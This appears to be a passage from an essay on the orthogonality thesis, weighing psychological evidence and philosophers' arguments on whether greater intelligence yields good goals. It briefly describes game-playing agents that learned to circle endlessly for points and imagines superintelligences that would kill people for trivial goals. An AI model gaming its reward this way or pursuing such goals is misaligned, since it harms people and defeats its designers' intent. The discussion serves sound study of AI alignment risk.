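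But a biased person can still produce a valid argument. Anyone can check whether "intelligence" changes its meaning between two premises, whatever Müller and Cannon hoped to find. People are also often better at spotting flaws in other people's arguments than in their own, so disagreement among able people makes flaws in this one easier to find. Premise 2 is only that people *often* reason in the service of their drives. If reasoning were almost always rationalization, we would also have to distrust the psychologists' reasoning, and therefore the evidence for the premise.

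This suspicion is a more serious problem for what people say about themselves. Müller and Cannon's claim depends on people knowing why their goals changed, and Nisbett and Wilson's results make that doubtful. The same doubt applies to a man who says he has thought hard about his ambition and decided to keep it, since he may never have considered the arguments against it fairly. Both sides therefore need evidence about what people do, and some independent way to check why they do it.

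### Intelligence and values that develop together

Heylighen objects to separating intelligence from values, partly on evolutionary grounds. He argues that the two developed together in living things because both helped the organism survive. Perception itself is selective. A bat's echolocation, for example, sorts its surroundings into insects to catch, obstacles to avoid and empty space. What an animal learns depends on what it needs, so it never has a neutral intelligence that could serve any goal equally well.

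Heylighen also argues that people have many competing values that hold one another in check, rather than one overriding goal. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers when he is less hungry that he wanted to lose weight. Heylighen sees this inconsistency as an advantage because it lets people adapt to unpredictable situations. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack this flexibility and so, in his view, would be less intelligent.

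If Heylighen is right, a superintelligence is unlikely to resemble the paperclip maximizer. But a mind with many values isn't necessarily kind. He traces wars and coups to an instinct for dominance that evolved along with the rest of human intelligence. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect that an intelligent mind would correct its worst goals.

Dung discusses a related argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the world may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. Dung points out that Railton's view is, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it concerns how minds usually develop. Dung argues that refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without having particular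 final goals.

Dung thinks reinforcement learning gives some reason to believe that intelligence and goals are independent. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as its designers intended. Dung admits it's an open question whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could do so, intelligence and goals would be less independent than they appear in games.

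### The moral realist's case

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. A realist could say that an intellect able to discover deep mathematical truths should be able to discover moral ones too, and would then see that paperclips aren't worth a single life. She might add that people already do something similar. Someone who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, as in Parfit's example, would presumably see on reflection that the day of the week makes no difference.

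Bostrom replies that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. The moral realist can object that it would be strange for a mind to master every subject except morality. Häggström gives a better answer. Intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs, so nobody expects a smarter machine to be more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If there are no objective moral truths, a superintelligence that cares only about winning at Go would have no reason to think that killing everyone is bad in itself, and its intelligence would help it avoid that false belief.

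Whether greater intelligence leads to moral belief therefore depends partly on whether there are moral truths to find, and experiments on people can't settle that. Even then, the belief would have to change what the agent does. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality leaned toward realism and about 41% toward internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both:

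0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27.

Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share of philosophers who hold both views is probably smaller. The realist's case against the thesis therefore seems to depend on a combination of views that most specialists don't hold, though counting philosophers doesn't show who is right.

Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's changing goals as a path through the set of possible goals. A path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but all paths end in the same place if moral truths exist and compel every sufficiently intelligent agent. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of end points, some much better for humanity than others. No person lives long enough or reflects thoroughly enough to show where such a path would end.

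### Possibility and forecast

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds could exist, and it doesn't predict which minds people will build. The two are easy to confuse, partly because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. A heavy smoker could in principle win a marathon, but that doesn't tell us how many winners smoke. Similarly, the thesis could be true whether one in a thousand or 900 in a thousand of the superintelligences that people might build would have dangerous goals.

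In a footnote, Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal its designers chose. He separately predicts that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Armstrong says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

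Heylighen's argument is more convincing against that forecast than against the thesis. If language models pick up human values from their training text, they have those values before anyone gives them a task. Heylighen claims that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make the idea plausible. "Never" is too strong, since further training can change a model's behavior, as it did in Howe and Carroll's experiments. Still, learning from people makes some goals more likely than others.

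The human record is only modest evidence about what goals AI systems will have. Intelligence hasn't reliably removed selfish drives in humans, the only species known to have general intelligence, so it would be unwise to count on intelligence alone to remove a machine's bad goals. But natural selection favored those drives because they helped people reproduce, while developers choose what to reward and can test the results. How often developers will succeed in producing good goals depends on their methods and incentives, which studies of human bias don't measure.

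### The best human evidence

The most useful human evidence for the thesis would come from someone with accurate beliefs who reflected fully on a drive and kept it anyway. Suppose a woman craves status. She knows that natural selection gave people this craving, that satisfying it has never made her happy for long and that it has hurt her friends. She considers the arguments against it for years without looking for excuses. Afterward she wants status as much as ever and pursues it with excellent judgment. She would resemble the imagined superintelligence much more closely than anyone who fools himself about his motives.

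Even this case would be hard to interpret. If she wishes she could stop caring about status, she has conflicting goals, like the addict. If she is glad to care about it, Müller and Cannon could say that she has found something worthwhile in it. The same problem arises with a mother who knows why natural selection made her love her own children most and wouldn't change that if she could, since her love may survive reflection because it is justified. The clearest case would be someone who agrees that a goal is worthless by every other standard, feels no conflict about it and pursues it anyway.

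Psychopaths may not be a fair test of whether people can understand morality without caring about it. Dung mentions them as possible real examples, but if Railton is right about their cognitive deficits, their understanding may be incomplete.

Experiments on bias are designed to detect distorted beliefs, so they rarely isolate people who judge the evidence accurately and remain selfish. Such people show no bias, which makes them look the same as unbiased people with no selfish drive. The experimenters also usually supply the goal, such as a cash prize, and don't ask participants to consider whether it is worth having.

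The closest results came almost by accident. When nobody mentioned morality, most of Batson's students took the better task and didn't claim afterward that this was moral, so they apparently didn't need to think well of what they had done. Some of Dana, Weber and Kuang's choosers also took the extra dollar even though they could see how much it would cost the stranger. But these were quick decisions with small stakes, and nobody knows whether the participants would have acted differently after a month's thought.

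A better study would measure how strongly a drive influences people's private conduct, teach them what is known about its origins and effects, and give them months to discuss the arguments against acting on it. Researchers would then test the accuracy of their beliefs, measure their conduct again, and compare people of different abilities. If the most able participants understood the arguments best but changed their conduct no more than the rest, that would support premise 3 far better than any experiment on bias has. Step 4 would still depend on arguments about minds unlike ours.
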